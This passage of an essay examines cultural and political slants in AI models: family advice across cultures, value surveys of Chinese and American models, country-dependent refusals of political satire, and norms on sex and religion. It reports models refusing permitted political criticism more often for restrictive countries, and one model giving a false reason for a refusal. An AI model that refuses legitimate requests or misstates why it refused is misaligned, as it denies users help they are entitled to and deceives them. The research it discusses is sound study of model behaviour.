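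Still, public opinion is a useful warning sign. Each answer that encourages someone to go might be defensible, but if assistants say the same to millions of people, many aging parents will lose help they were counting on. An assistant's leanings can affect a whole generation, far more people than the few clients a human adviser has. Jeripity Venkata concedes that the audit measures how models behave, not what users in these countries want. To learn that, researchers would have to show the advice to Nigerians, including some the age of Ngozi's parents.

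### American answers from Chinese models

Researchers noticed a Western slant in language models well before these assistants existed. In 2023 one group found that GPT models answered the World Values Survey more like people in countries culturally close to the United States than like people elsewhere. Another group gave ChatGPT a questionnaire in five languages and got strongly individualist answers in all of them. Nearly all the early evidence came from American models, so nobody could tell whether the slant came from American developers or from the text that every developer uses.

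Chinese models make it possible to separate the two. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other has 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people.

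To compare the answers, the researchers adjusted for the fact that some people and models give higher ratings overall. They then measured how closely two patterns of high and low ratings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. On both questionnaires, the models' answers were more like Americans' than like Chinese people's. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' match with Americans was about 0.3 higher than their match with Chinese people, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the slant only slightly.

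An earlier study found the opposite, with Chinese models giving collectivist answers and American models individualist ones. But Haslett and colleagues point out that it compared four models with only 30 people, all Chinese university students.

The newer study has weaknesses too. Five models refused to answer some of the World Values Survey questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable, so the main comparison excludes them. The moral questionnaire also does a poor job of distinguishing Chinese respondents from American ones. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, although every model's answers leaned toward the Americans' much more strongly.

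A model that picks the same numbers as an American might not give Ngozi the advice an American would. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) found that reordering the answer choices can change a model's answers, and that models often matched people in different cultures better when they could answer freely. The April 2026 audit let models answer freely and still found that they leaned toward personal choice, but it included no Chinese models. We don't yet know whether a Chinese assistant would be more likely to tell Ngozi to stay.

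### Where the slant comes from

The Chinese government requires models to reflect "socialist core values". If Chinese companies meant to comply and still produced models that answer like Americans, their intentions cannot fully explain those answers. Haslett and colleagues suggest several other explanations but call them speculative because companies keep their training data secret.

About half the text on the internet is in English, so models may learn English speakers' values simply because they are trained on as much text as possible. Training models to be harmless may have a similar effect. Americans and the models both gave their highest ratings to statements about caring for others and preventing suffering, while Chinese participants gave these statements only about average ratings.

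A third possibility is that some Chinese developers trained their models on answers from American ones. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. If that is the main cause, the export claim is partly right, because American developers' choices would be reaching users through Chinese models. If ordinary web text is the main cause, critics should worry less about what developers believe and more about which languages and communities supply the text. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing models before and after each stage of training.

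The developer's choices still seem to matter. The investor Tunguz (2026) describes a test in which The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models. Most landed in the half of the survey's map associated with self-expression and individualism. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 were nearly identical, while R1 was far from V4 Flash, a later DeepSeek model. Tunguz concludes that training choices predict a model's values better than which company made it. A developer can therefore probably change a slant that nobody intended, and one who knowingly leaves it in place is making a choice.

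### How much models know about local norms

One apparent remedy is for an assistant to adapt its advice to the user's country, giving more weight to family duty when it learns that Ngozi is Nigerian. To do this well, it would have to know what Nigerians think.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested that knowledge by asking GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios in a survey. Each scenario paired a behavior, such as talking, with a situation.

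All four models underestimated the differences between societies. On average, the spread between societies in their predictions was 43 to 49 percent of the spread in the survey, or about half after correcting for sampling error. Within a single society, however, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did.

The models were also poor at predicting which societies would approve more of a behavior. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings across societies, averaged over the scenarios, ranged from 0.23 for Claude to 0.33 for Gemini. The models did badly on talking and reading a newspaper but better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behavior.

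Asking in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies, it restored between 22 and 69 percent of the missing variation between societies, depending on the model. But some of the added differences were wrong. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models could reproduce that difference in English or Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. Three of the four gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Yet Americans' actual ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th closest to the models' ratings. By default, the models seem to reflect their predictions of American views, which differ from what Americans actually think. Something similar might explain why Americans in the audit also received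 more individualist advice than their survey score would suggest.

The human survey used convenience samples, and about 70 percent of participants were students. That could matter, but GPT-5 was barely more accurate when asked to predict students' answers. It is less certain that the results apply to family advice, because models may be more accurate about filial duty, which people have written about for millennia, than about reading newspapers in odd places. Until somebody tests this directly, a developer has little reason to trust an assistant's predictions of what families in Lagos expect.

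### Stereotypes and power within the family

Even if an assistant had exact figures for the share of Nigerians who believe that an eldest daughter should stay, it could not determine from them whether Ngozi believes it. As the anthropologists' dispute showed, every culture has dissenters, and national averages obscure them.

For this reason, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) object to sorting people into groups. They warn that it can erase individual differences or even stereotype people, and propose fitting a model to each person's own values. Yao and colleagues reply that learning one person's values takes a lot of data, and that individual preferences cannot settle questions that depend on relationships and shared expectations. An assistant could not infer from Ngozi's preferences alone how her parents will understand her departure. But Yao and colleagues also found that when models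 imitate members of a culture, they show too little diversity and overrepresent particular subgroups.

Adaptation can also favor whoever already has the most power in a family. In the audit, the wife's husband and both families agree that she should stop working. She may have turned to an assistant because nobody at home would take her side. If the assistant adapts to a country where most people agree with the husband, it will side with him too.

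The older generation doesn't always have the power, though. Ngozi has a profession and an offer from Toronto, while her parents may be frail and short of money. If she leaves, a younger sister may have to give up her studies to look after them. An assistant that thinks only about Ngozi's freedom could be siding with the strongest person in the family. It should ask what would happen to the others before assuming that the user is the one who needs protection.

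Marriage needs a firmer rule. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the "free and full consent" of both spouses, a principle that later treaties repeat. This principle does not rule out arranged marriage, in which a family proposes a match that either person may refuse. An assistant can help a user consider a match her parents suggested, but it should not help her parents force her to accept it. If she says that relatives have taken her passport or threatened her, it should help her find safety, even if most people in her country think daughters should obey their families.

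Other kinds of adaptation are much less controversial. Ngozi needs to know whether Canada will recognize her qualifications, what a carer costs in Lagos and whether her parents could join her later. An Indian user in her position should hear about a 2007 law that obliges adult children to support parents who cannot support themselves. These answers depend on where the user lives, but the assistant doesn't have to guess her values. When values matter, the assistant can ask. In Meta's 2025 forum, people in India and the United States said they would rather be asked than have an agent infer their culture.

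### Is it neutral to leave the choice to the user?

Suppose the assistant describes Ngozi's options, explains what each would mean for her and her parents, and asks what matters most to her, but makes no recommendation. This looks like a fair rule for users in any country.

Critics can reply that this approach is still individualism, only more polite. Asking Ngozi what matters most to her treats the decision as hers, which rejects her view if she believes it belongs to the whole family. Someone brought up to believe that leaving their parents is unthinkable also does not weigh it against a higher salary, but a list of options puts the two side by side. Self-determination is itself disputed. SCRIPTS, a Berlin research group, asks people in its *Public Attitudes Towards the Liberal Script (PALS) Master Questionnaire* to place themselves between letting everyone live as they want and having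 everyone live by society's values.

Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A rule is neutral in aim if it is not meant to promote any particular way of life, and neutral in effect if it leaves every way of life as popular as it was before. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. An assistant that asks millions of people what they want may gradually lead them to see family decisions as personal ones, even if its developer does not intend this.

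Defenders of the rule can point out that it lets users decide by their own values, which need not be individualist. Ngozi might answer that an eldest daughter stays with her parents. The assistant would then help her decline the offer or look for a better job in Lagos.

The assistant is talking to Ngozi alone and knows her parents only from her description. If it does not leave the decision to her, it must either make the decision itself or defer to a family it has never heard from. A Nigerian who believes in parental authority has no obvious reason to hand that authority to an American company's software. This is the best argument for the rule, because even people who reject individualism can accept it.

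The critics are still right about how assistants ask questions. "What do you want?" prompts Ngozi to think about her own wishes, while "What do you think you owe your parents, and who should help you decide?" leaves room for duty and for other people. The assistant could include the option of postponing her answer until the family has talked. It could also suggest asking an uncle to mediate, if she says that her family settles disputes that way. Researchers could ask people in Nigeria, China and the Netherlands which wording seems fairer.

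A list of options may also disappoint a user who wants a verdict, particularly one used to clear answers from elders. If Ngozi asks the assistant what it would do, it can give a recommendation and state the assumption behind it. For example, it could advise her to ask the hospital for a later start date, assuming that her parents cannot manage without her and nobody else can help. She can then reject the assumption if it is wrong.

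Leaving the choice to the user is therefore a reasonable default, as long as the assistant doesn't treat independence as the goal. People from traditions that value obedience and people from traditions that value freedom can both accept this default as a limit on what a machine may decide. They are much less likely to agree that a good life is one a person has chosen for herself, and an assistant can help Ngozi without claiming this.

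## Political criticism, sex and religion

Ngozi's parents may dislike an assistant's advice, but they would hardly mind her asking for it. With politics, sex and religion, many people object to the request itself. A Thai royalist, for example, objects to any joke about the king, however balanced. Agreement in OpenAI's ranking exercise was lower on political and sexual content than on honesty, and evidence from other sources suggests the same pattern.

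### Flyers and limericks about the powerful

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test of ten models from six companies. The Board reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. In March 2026, the Board's researchers sent each model seven prompts in English. Two asked for criticism of a leader or government, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support the government, and two asked for material that justified or depicted violence.

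The researchers chose five places that actively prosecute criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, they named four targets, such as the president or the ruling party, and repeated every prompt five times. On average, the models refused to write 14 percent of the flyers and limericks about the free places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The table shows eight of the ten models.

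| Model | Developer | Refusals, free places (%) | Refusals, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0 | 0 |

Google made both a model with a large gap and a model with none, so training on the world's text does not inevitably produce a gap. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the figures are weak evidence about their successors.

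The models' refusals did not simply follow local law. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Llama wrote all five requested flyers against President Erdoğan. It refused all five against China's leader, Xi Jinping, and all five against each of the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, where people may criticize the government freely, but only 7.5 percent of those about the other four free places. The model may have associated Taiwan with China, though the study cannot show this.

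The Oversight Board argues that models are carrying censorship abroad because its researchers sent the prompts from Australia, but the prompts didn't mention Australia. A request that begins by announcing a protest in Thailand could easily come from someone in Bangkok who might go to prison for handing out the flyer. Some refusals may therefore reflect concern for the user rather than respect for the king. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, which is consistent with this explanation. Adding "I live in Brisbane" to half the prompts would help separate the two explanations.

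Concern for the user does not excuse a false explanation. Claude Sonnet refused to write one flyer against Erdoğan on the grounds that it could not target any world leader, "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. A user who saw only the refusal would wrongly believe that the model treated all world leaders this way.

### Exports from Beijing as well as California

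When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the free governments, often citing democratic values, as critics of exported Western values would expect. But they were also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. Risk came up in the model's reasoning in 57 percent of those answers, compared with 12 percent for the free places.

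The two DeepSeek models stood out on China. All 60 opinions that V3.2 gave about Chinese leaders and institutions were favorable, as were 84 percent of R1's. The researchers ran both models through an American cloud service with its content filters off, so a filter in China cannot explain the answers. The cause was in the models themselves, so it remains wherever people install them.

American models can absorb a government's views without any instruction from their developers. According to Fortune (2026), a study in *Nature* found that Chinese state-controlled media enter training data and can influence answers about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that when asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that people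 do not generally consider it one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

This complicates the export claim, which says that an assistant's norms come from the people who built it. No American developer announced a policy of protecting the Thai king from criticism. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* describes the result as restrictive laws in one place affecting people's rights elsewhere. The critics are still right that people receive norms they never chose, but some of those norms come from governments that the developers' employees would criticize.

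The results also weaken the case for a popular remedy, training assistants on more text from each country. Where a government censors the press and the internet, the available text overrepresents what the government permits, so a model trained on it would learn the government's position along with the local language.

### Chinese content rules and OpenAI's even-handedness

China openly requires what American models seem to have picked up by accident. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "socialist core values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. The list also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, which many other governments restrict.

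A technical standard from 2024 turned these duties into tests. Providers prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95 percent of them. They also prepare at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of those. Chinese regulators therefore want a model that discusses politics within limits the state has set, rather than one that avoids the subject.

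OpenAI starts from the user's freedom to inquire. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant takes an objective point of view by default but will argue for almost any position on request. OpenAI approves of an answer that makes the case for Stalin as a good leader while mentioning the millions who died under him. It also approves of a plain account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. An assistant breaks the rule if it says the subject is beyond its scope or describes the square's architecture and parades instead.

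Even-handedness also means not imposing Western judgments. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the jirga, a council that settles disputes under Pashtun customary law. The assistant should explain why many communities value the jirga and why some of its rulings have drawn criticism, without adding that modern courts ought to replace it.

The two systems differ on who may declare a question settled. OpenAI also treats some questions as settled, as a Chinese official could point out, since its model will not present slavery as an open issue. But a user can still ask the model to explain how slaveholders defended themselves, and no slaveholder gains power from the answer. The Chinese rules protect the government that wrote them. People who distrust all governments, including their own, have a reason to prefer a rule that no government can use to protect itself.

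Such a rule is hardly universal in practice. The Oversight Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime, although many seldom enforce these laws against political critics. The Board judges the restrictive laws by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression. China signed that treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has not signed. AI companies also face political pressure outside authoritarian states. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy against "ideologically motivated distortions" in models' factual answers. To enforce it, the agency would have to decide what an undistorted answer is.

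### Wrong without a victim

People also disagree about sex and religion because they differ over whether an act that hurts nobody can be wrong. In *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), the anthropologist Richard Shweder and two colleagues compared how adults and children in Bhubaneswar, a temple city in eastern India, and in a Chicago neighborhood judged 39 short incidents. Both groups condemned a man who kicked a sleeping dog and a father who broke a promise to his son. But people in Bhubaneswar considered it a grave wrong for an eldest son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

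Shweder later sorted moral reasons into three kinds. An ethic of autonomy concerns harm, rights and fairness; an ethic of community concerns duty and rank; and an ethic of divinity concerns purity and the sacred. He argued that people everywhere use all three, but that educated Americans rely mostly on autonomy.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues thought Shweder had misread his evidence. If people in Bhubaneswar believe that a son's impurity endangers his father's soul, they would see the haircut as harming him. The two groups would then share a rule against harm but disagree about what happens to the dead.

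Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tested this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993). They told 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre about acts meant to be offensive but harmless. In one story, a woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. Many participants said that such acts were wrong even when they could not name anyone who had suffered. Turiel's explanation does not easily cover these judgments.

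Social class affected people's judgments more than their city did. Well-off, educated people in Recife judged the stories more like their counterparts in Philadelphia than like their poorer neighbors. If a developer's staff think that anything harmless is acceptable, many Brazilian graduates would agree with them, but many Americans who never went to college would not. A separate setting for Brazil would not account for these class differences.

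Still, people can condemn an act without wanting an assistant to refuse to discuss it. Someone disgusted by the flag story might want help writing an essay about why it is disgusting. None of these researchers asked people whether an assistant should discuss the acts they condemned.

### Kissing at a job interview

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures (2025)* reports the results of the 90-society survey that Eriksson and colleagues used to test models' knowledge of local norms. The survey's 25,422 participants rated 150 combinations of an everyday behavior and a situation, such as cursing at a funeral or eating on a bus. They also answered questions about whether someone who disapproved would object that the behavior was vulgar, was inconsiderate or made no sense.

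People in very different societies gave the same reasons. The researchers split the societies into two halves by how much weight people gave to protecting individuals, as opposed to loyalty, authority and purity. They asked, for example, whether it was better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Sweden scored highest for protecting individuals and Ethiopia lowest. Yet the two halves agreed almost perfectly about which behaviors were vulgar, such as kissing at a job interview (a correlation of 0.96), and closely about which were inconsiderate, such as laughing out loud in a library (0.92).

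Societies differed more in how much weight they gave these objections. Those that emphasized protecting individuals were more permissive overall and minded vulgarity less, but they were stricter about inconsiderate behavior. Even so, norms varied far more between situations than between societies.

The researchers also compared their results with a survey from 2000 to 2003 that covered 26 of the same societies, 22 of which they used in their main analysis. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, while flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in more than four-fifths of them. Most changes were small, about half a point or less on a six-point scale.

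Norms against vulgar behavior became stricter, although the researchers had predicted that it would become more acceptable as concern about purity declined. They suggest that people may now regard vulgarity as a way of hurting others, which would fit Turiel's argument that offenses against purity are really about harm. Acceptance of cursing, however, rose slightly.

The participants' average age was 27, and older people might be stricter. Because of local restrictions, researchers could not ask about kissing in Saudi Arabia, or about kissing, flirting or breaking a religious rule in Kuwait.

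The agreement about what counts as vulgar is useful for assistants. Models underestimate how much everyday norms differ between societies, but a developer does not need an accurate account of those differences to set a default against swearing. Hardly anyone will mind its absence, and a user who wants coarse language can ask for it. The survey helps less with blasphemy, since none of its 15 behaviors concerned the sacred.

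### Moral judgments in 25 countries

The Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) covers more contentious behavior. In 2025, Pew asked more than 30,000 people in 25 countries whether each of nine behaviors was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table shows the percentage of people in seven of these countries who called each of five behaviors unacceptable.

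| Country | Married people having an affair | Homosexuality | Viewing pornography | Having an abortion | Using marijuana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 83 | 96 | 85 | 86 | 83 |
| Indonesia | 92 | 93 | 85 | 93 | 91 |
| Turkey | 92 | 80 | 69 | 51 | 82 |
| United States | 90 | 39 | 52 | 47 | 23 |
| Japan | 65 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 70 |
| Sweden | 77 | 5 | 36 | 5 | 59 |
| Germany | 55 | 5 | 28 | 15 | 25 |

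At least half of the people in every country condemned affairs, and fewer than half in each called using contraceptives unacceptable. Countries disagreed widely about homosexuality. The share of people who called it unacceptable ranged from 5 to 96 percent.

The table shows that people in Western countries often disagree with each other and sometimes agree with people in non-Western ones. Swedes are far more tolerant of abortion than Americans but much stricter about marijuana. Americans condemn affairs about as often as Turks do. If assistants passed on American opinion, Swedish users would have as much reason to complain as Turkish users.

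People within a country also disagree. In Greece, 40 percent of men but only 20 percent of women consider homosexuality unacceptable. In Spain and South Korea, women are 22 percentage points more likely than men to object to pornography. Opinions can change quickly and in either direction. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyans who thought divorce was wrong fell from 59 to 30 percent, while in India it rose from 53 to 65 percent. An assistant designed to match Kenyan opinion in 2013 would now express a view that most Kenyans do not hold.

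Pew asked about behavior, not about what an assistant may say. A Nigerian nurse who thinks homosexuality is wrong may still want accurate information for a gay patient, and a gay teenager in Lagos needs it even more. Their neighbors' opinions are no reason for an assistant to withhold medical facts from either of them.

Explicit fiction is different because nobody needs it in the same way. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred erotica outside contexts such as art and science, and neither users nor businesses could override the ban. The company said it was exploring how to allow erotica for adults. Most Germans would probably find the ban too strict, while most Indonesians might want to keep it. A setting that each adult can change would suit both groups better than a worldwide ban, provided it is off by default and the company can keep children from turning it on.

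### A poem mocking a king or a prophet

Suppose Anan, a Thai student in Melbourne, asks an assistant for a limerick mocking the king of Thailand. Thai law punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison. Many Thais revere the monarchy, but thousands joined protests in 2020 that called for its reform.

An assistant could refuse to mock any head of state. This would treat them all alike but deprive people everywhere of an old way of criticizing the powerful. It could instead follow the law of the country the joke is about, as Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do when it refused a request for a flyer and cited Thailand's ban on insulting royalty. Any government could then protect itself from ridicule around the world by passing a harsh enough law. Or the assistant could write limericks about every ruler on the same terms and comply with legal limits only where they apply.

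Under the third policy, the assistant writes Anan's limerick but can still consider his safety. Thai prosecutors can charge citizens for insults made abroad, so the assistant should warn him that posting the poem under his own name could lead to his arrest when he flies home. That warning serves him better than a refusal and leaves the decision to him. A Thai royalist will still object, but can hardly say that the assistant singled out the Thai king.

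Suppose somebody asks for a satirical poem about Muhammad. A ruler's power to punish critics is a strong reason to help the critics. That reason applies to clerics who govern in Muhammad's name, but less clearly to Muhammad himself.

OpenAI forbids content that demeans people for their religion, and users cannot lift the ban. Its rules protect believers but not their beliefs. The anthropologist Saba Mahmood, writing about the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, argued that this distinction does not fit how many devout Muslims experience such mockery. They try to model their lives on the Prophet and feel close to him, so ridicule of him wounds them personally. On this view, a rule that separates people from their beliefs favors a secular idea of religion.

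Mahmood explains the injury but does not show who should prevent it. Members of other faiths feel similar injuries, and a central claim of one faith can be blasphemy in another. An assistant that avoided everything hurtful to any believer could not explain why Jews do not accept Jesus as the Messiah.

Governments have moved some way toward protecting people rather than doctrines. For over a decade, Muslim-majority states sponsored UN resolutions against the "defamation of religions", and Western states voted against them. In 2011 the Human Rights Council adopted a compromise by consensus, Resolution 16/18, which dropped the phrase and condemned intolerance, discrimination and incitement to violence against people because of their religion. Many of the states that accepted it kept their blasphemy laws, so the agreement to condemn attacks on Muslims does not extend to jokes about Muhammad.

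A developer can therefore claim broad support for refusing to help a user taunt Muslims, but not for either writing or refusing a comic poem about Muhammad. Consistency is easier to defend. An assistant that will write such a poem about Jesus or Krishna should not refuse one about Muhammad only because the developer fears violence. The same policy will still offend some believers more than others, since attitudes to satire differ between traditions. An assistant can reduce the offence by never volunteering mockery and by offering serious criticism when the user seems to want an argument more than an insult.

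### Protecting children from sexual exploitation

Nearly every government supports one rule about sex, a ban on sexual content involving minors. The technology site BGR quotes OpenAI's version, which applies "under any circumstances". The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to protect children from sexual exploitation, including its use in pornography. Every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, and the United States has ratified a separate protocol that requires countries to outlaw child pornography.

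The rule would do worse on the attested test. Many societies have married girls off in their early teens, and some families still do. The anthropologist Jacob Hickman told the Deseret News that people everywhere recognize a duty to protect the vulnerable but differ on who counts as vulnerable. The convention allows a country to set adulthood below 18.

Making the rule specific produces some disagreement too. In 2014 Japan banned possessing abuse images of real children but not drawings, while Britain bans some drawings as well. Defenders of Japan's exception say that a drawing has no victim, the argument that divided Haidt's participants. But the disagreement is about invented children. No government defends making such images of real ones, and an assistant that refuses to make either kind loses very little of value.

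The ban keeps this support only if developers apply it to sexualized content and not to every mention of children and sex. An assistant that refused every mention would turn away people the rule is meant to protect, such as a thirteen-year-old with questions about puberty or a survivor of abuse who needs help describing it to the police.

### Saying openly that a topic is restricted

People who disagree about what to restrict might still agree that an assistant should admit when it is withholding something. The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has shaped a refusal, and to identify the jurisdiction and the restriction. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) promises that each response in products such as ChatGPT will indicate what type of information the company has removed for legal reasons, and why, without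 revealing it.

This norm follows from the ban on deception. A user who asks about Tiananmen Square and receives only a description of its parades will form a false picture, even if every sentence is accurate. With a notice, she at least knows there is something to look for elsewhere. Someone who supports the restriction, such as a Thai royalist who thinks the law is just, can also accept the notice because he has no reason to be ashamed of the law.

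Even censors have tolerated such notices. The Chinese search engine Baidu has told users that it left out some results because of laws and policies. Other governments insist on secrecy. India's rules on blocking websites, for instance, require the requests and the action taken on them to be kept confidential. A strict form of the norm, which requires companies to name who ordered a restriction, therefore fails the agreed test. More governments would accept a weaker form, in which the assistant says only that it cannot discuss something for legal reasons.

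A notice must also be true, but models often can't identify why they refuse a request. The Oversight Board warns that models' explanations are unreliable even when they sound confident. Developers would have to attach notices to the restrictions they deliberately imposed and test for those their models learned by accident. When the cause of a refusal is unknown, saying "I can't help with this" is more honest than citing an invented policy.

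Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should generally refuse rather than lie, but it may act as if it doesn't know something when even a refusal would reveal dangerous or confidential information. This exception is defensible for a chemical weapon recipe, since confirming a user's guess could help them build the weapon. But a government could try to use the same reasoning to justify hiding a massacre it wants people to forget, so the exception should not extend to public history.

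### Local settings or one standard

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. This version would speak the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said that the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would still offer the ordinary ChatGPT there and tell users when local law blocked an answer.

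The case for local settings is partly practical. A company that ignores a country's laws may lose access to it, and users there would then lose help with leases and medicines as well as political questions. People can also fairly ask for an assistant that does not embarrass them in front of their families. In Meta's forums, participants preferred agents tailored to their culture or region.

But a government that orders a local version of an assistant may not want what its people want. In the United Arab Emirates, such a version would serve dissenters worst. Facts are also the same in every country, so if a war killed 10,000 civilians, an assistant should not report a smaller number in the country whose army killed them.

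A standard of free inquiry is not neutral either, because it favors people who want to ask over people who would prefer that nobody did. But a believer who dislikes satire can avoid requesting it, while a citizen under a national restriction has no way to opt out. Users can hurt others with the satire they receive, but local courts can deal with its publication without preventing everyone from requesting it.

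OpenAI sensibly lets localization change the language and tone of its consumer products, but not the substance or balance of the facts. Under its 2025 rules, however, it only encouraged businesses and organizations to do the same. A ministry could therefore give its staff a politically slanted version, and if it later gave that version to schools, the children would have no way to tell it was slanted. A developer could close this gap by requiring any customer that alters factual answers to show users a notice.

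Where a law does force a company to withhold something, the company can limit the damage by applying the restriction only in that country. Social media companies already block some posts in one country while leaving them visible elsewhere. This is harder with an AI model because a restriction trained into it affects every user, though a separate filter can apply to a single country. Albergotti expects governments to have trouble controlling open models small enough to run on a phone, which dissidents could modify and share. Such models would help people get around a local filter, but as the DeepSeek results show, a downloaded model can itself reflect a government's preferences.
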